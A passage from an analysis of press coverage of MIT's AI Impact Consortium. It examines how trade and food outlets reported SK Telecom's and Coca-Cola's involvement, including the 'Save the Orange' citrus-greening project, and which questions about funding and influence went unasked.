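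The trade publications mostly added background on SK Telecom. RCR Wireless News ended its article with several paragraphs on Aster, an AI assistant that the company planned to test with North American users from March. Mobile World Live and Total Telecom mentioned SK Telecom's restructuring the previous December. Total Telecom also described an alliance in which SK Telecom, Deutsche Telekom, e&, Singtel and SoftBank were to develop language models for phone companies. This background helped readers who follow the telecoms business see that the consortium was one of several AI partnerships for SK Telecom, but it added nothing about MIT.

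Total Telecom made one observation of its own, that the research projects "have not yet been stated". No other report found from that week mentioned that MIT had launched the consortium without naming any projects.

The same sentence in Total Telecom, however, said that "the consortium" would select the projects. SK Telecom had said that the consortium's faculty leaders would "play a central role" in selecting projects, finding research teams and managing the work. The other three reports left the point out, so among the February reports it appears only in the copied releases. It is one of the few public statements about who would choose the research. SK Telecom, itself a member of the consortium, didn't say whether the members would have a vote.

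### What happened to the 25 papers

SK Telecom wrote that MIT faculty had published 25 papers on generative AI "in the past year" and presented this as a sign of the university's interest in "AI-enabled industrial transformation". That number is implausibly low for all the faculty's work on the subject. SK Telecom probably meant the collection of impact papers, for which MIT Sloan gave the same number.

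Total Telecom kept the phrase "in the past year", while RCR Wireless News changed it to "in 2024". The Korea Times and Mobile World Live left out the papers. The year before February 2025 isn't the same as the calendar year 2024, but if these were the impact papers, RCR's date was correct and arguably clearer than the original, because MIT released them in March 2024.

The description of the papers was more misleading than the date, and neither publication corrected it. The impact papers covered much more than business, but SK Telecom's release presented them as evidence of an interest in industry, and Total Telecom repeated that MIT had been studying "industrial transformation".

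### The student newspaper

The Tech is the only outlet found to have interviewed anyone at MIT around the launch. Its interview with Kornbluth covered the consortium along with her other programmes and the threat to federal research money, which none of the telecoms reports mentioned.

The Tech's article included two sentences about the consortium, drawn from Kornbluth's email to the campus. It referred to "industry leaders" without naming any of the six companies. The rest of its section on generative AI was about teaching. The article doesn't say whether Kornbluth expected company money to make up for any of the research cuts she was discussing.

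### Coca-Cola's announcement

Coca-Cola published *The Coca‑Cola Company Joins MIT AI Impact Consortium to Tackle Real-World Problems* on 4 September 2025. It said it had joined the "newly established" consortium, though MIT had named it as a founding member in February. The release listed the original six members but not InterSystems, which had joined in April. Coca-Cola may have drafted the release around the time of the launch and held it back. If so, someone revised it later, because it calls Chandrakasan provost, a post he took up in July.

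The trade press didn't correct the date or the list. Food Manufacturing's *Coca‑Cola Joins MIT AI Consortium* called the consortium a "new MIT-led initiative" and named the same six companies. MIT News, reporting on the consortium's symposium later that month, correctly dated the launch to February.

Coca-Cola did have news about a project called "Save the Orange", which aims to fight citrus greening (huanglongbing, or HLB), a bacterial disease with no known cure. An insect, the Asian citrus psyllid, carries it from tree to tree. According to Coca-Cola, the disease has infected nearly all of Florida's orange trees since 2004. In Brazil, the world's largest orange producer, it had reached almost 48% of the main citrus belt by September 2025, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported using data from Fundecitrus, an industry-funded research group.

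Coca-Cola also warned, without giving a source, that the world's orange supply "could vanish in the next 25 years" without better ways to detect, manage and treat the disease. Food Dive attributed the forecast to Coca-Cola, while Food Manufacturing stated the threat as fact. FreshPlaza's *Coca-Cola and MIT use AI to fight citrus greening* credited the forecast to "researchers".

Fundecitrus published more mixed figures a week after Coca-Cola's release. Insurance Journal reported that infections in Brazil had risen for an eighth year and that Fundecitrus had cut its 2025/26 harvest forecast by 2.5%, to 306.74 million boxes. That was still about a third more than the previous season's 230.9 million. One better harvest can't show what will happen over 25 years, but such a striking forecast needed a source.

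### Who runs "Save the Orange"?

Coca-Cola developed the project with Fundecitrus and Invaio Sciences. Brazilian citrus growers and juice companies set up Fundecitrus in 1977. Invaio is a biotechnology company that sells Trecise, a treatment for citrus greening. Coca-Cola said that "a team of MIT professors and industry leaders" had already begun research, but it did not name any of the professors.

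The fullest account is The Packer's *How Save the Citrus Project is Part of a 'Revolutionary Moment'*, which includes interviews with Christina Ruggiero, who runs Coca-Cola's nutrition business, and Amy O'Shea, Invaio's chief executive. Ruggiero described four lines of research: strengthening the trees' immunity, studying the psyllids, understanding the bacteria, and finding a way to get a treatment into the tree. The team was building a database from decades of earlier studies, and Microsoft had helped develop a platform for sharing findings. After a kickoff at MIT, the researchers were to visit Brazilian groves in November. They would test possible treatments in greenhouses and nurseries before trying them with growers.

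It is less clear which part of MIT was involved. Callies (2025), in *Save the Orange Initiative Aims to Address HLB*, listed MIT Solve, a separate programme that runs competitions for solutions to social problems, and didn't mention the consortium. Both MIT Solve and the consortium may have taken part.

Coca-Cola's own wording added to the confusion over whose project it was. The company wrote that its membership "comes as they kick off their Project", where "they" could mean Coca-Cola or the consortium. FreshPlaza took it to mean Coca-Cola. Food Manufacturing called the Project "the consortium's Project", and Food Dive and Supply Chain Dive, which ran the same text, called it "the group's first major initiative". The Packer called it the consortium's first project but also said that Coca-Cola had launched it.

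MIT had already chosen 55 proposals for seed grants by June, MIT EECS reported, so "Save the Orange" was not the consortium's first project. It may have been the first large project that a member company started, which would fit Food Dive's word "major," but no budget has turned up to show how large it was.

The claim that the project belonged to the consortium is also doubtful. In Coca-Cola's release, Chandrakasan welcomed the company as a member and said it would help MIT identify "pressing challenges", but he didn't mention oranges. The evidence best fits a Coca-Cola project, linked to its membership, in which MIT researchers took part. The consortium may have approved it or helped pay for it, but none of these reports establishes either.

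The consortium's home page described founding members as paying for projects that MIT researchers propose, but Ruggiero's account suggests that the idea for this one came from Coca-Cola. When the company was considering what kind of partnership to have with MIT, she told The Packer, "I flagged this as something really important that we can do." This is the clearest public example of a member company choosing a subject for MIT's researchers. The subject also matters to people outside Coca-Cola, especially farmers, and Ruggiero promised that the results would be "open-sourced" for growers everywhere.

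Coca-Cola's promise is hard to interpret because Invaio, which is part of the project, makes money from a treatment for the disease. The Packer didn't say whether the promise would cover improvements to that treatment, Trecise, or only new discoveries.

The two farming publications also repeated Invaio's claims about the product without comment from an outside citrus scientist, and the claims differ. Callies reported that Trecise raises yields by 30% on average, while O'Shea told The Packer that it reduces "drop", the fruit that falls before harvest, by an average of 30%. These could be separate results, but cutting drop by 30% doesn't necessarily raise yields by 30%. If a tree loses 40 of every 100 oranges, cutting that loss by 30% lets the grower pick 72 instead of 60, a gain of 20%.

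### What reporters didn't ask

Searches on the consortium and its members, including some that named the Boston Globe and Indian business newspapers, found no report on the consortium by a large international, Boston, Indian or higher-education outlet. They also found no published criticism. More coverage may exist, because the searches didn't include the Korean-language press, which probably took an interest in SK Telecom's part, and none looked specifically for higher-education coverage or criticism.

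In the coverage found, nobody reported what a company paid to join or asked who would own an invention from the research. SK Telecom said in its release that it planned to discuss its development strategy with the other founding members, including its rival OpenAI. The telecoms press was well placed to ask what the company would hold back, but none of the four reports covered this.

The food press could have asked who was paying for "Save the Orange" and what MIT's professors had agreed to do. Ruggiero's remark about suggesting the topic gave The Packer an obvious chance to ask how much influence members have over the research, but its article moves on to Microsoft's platform.
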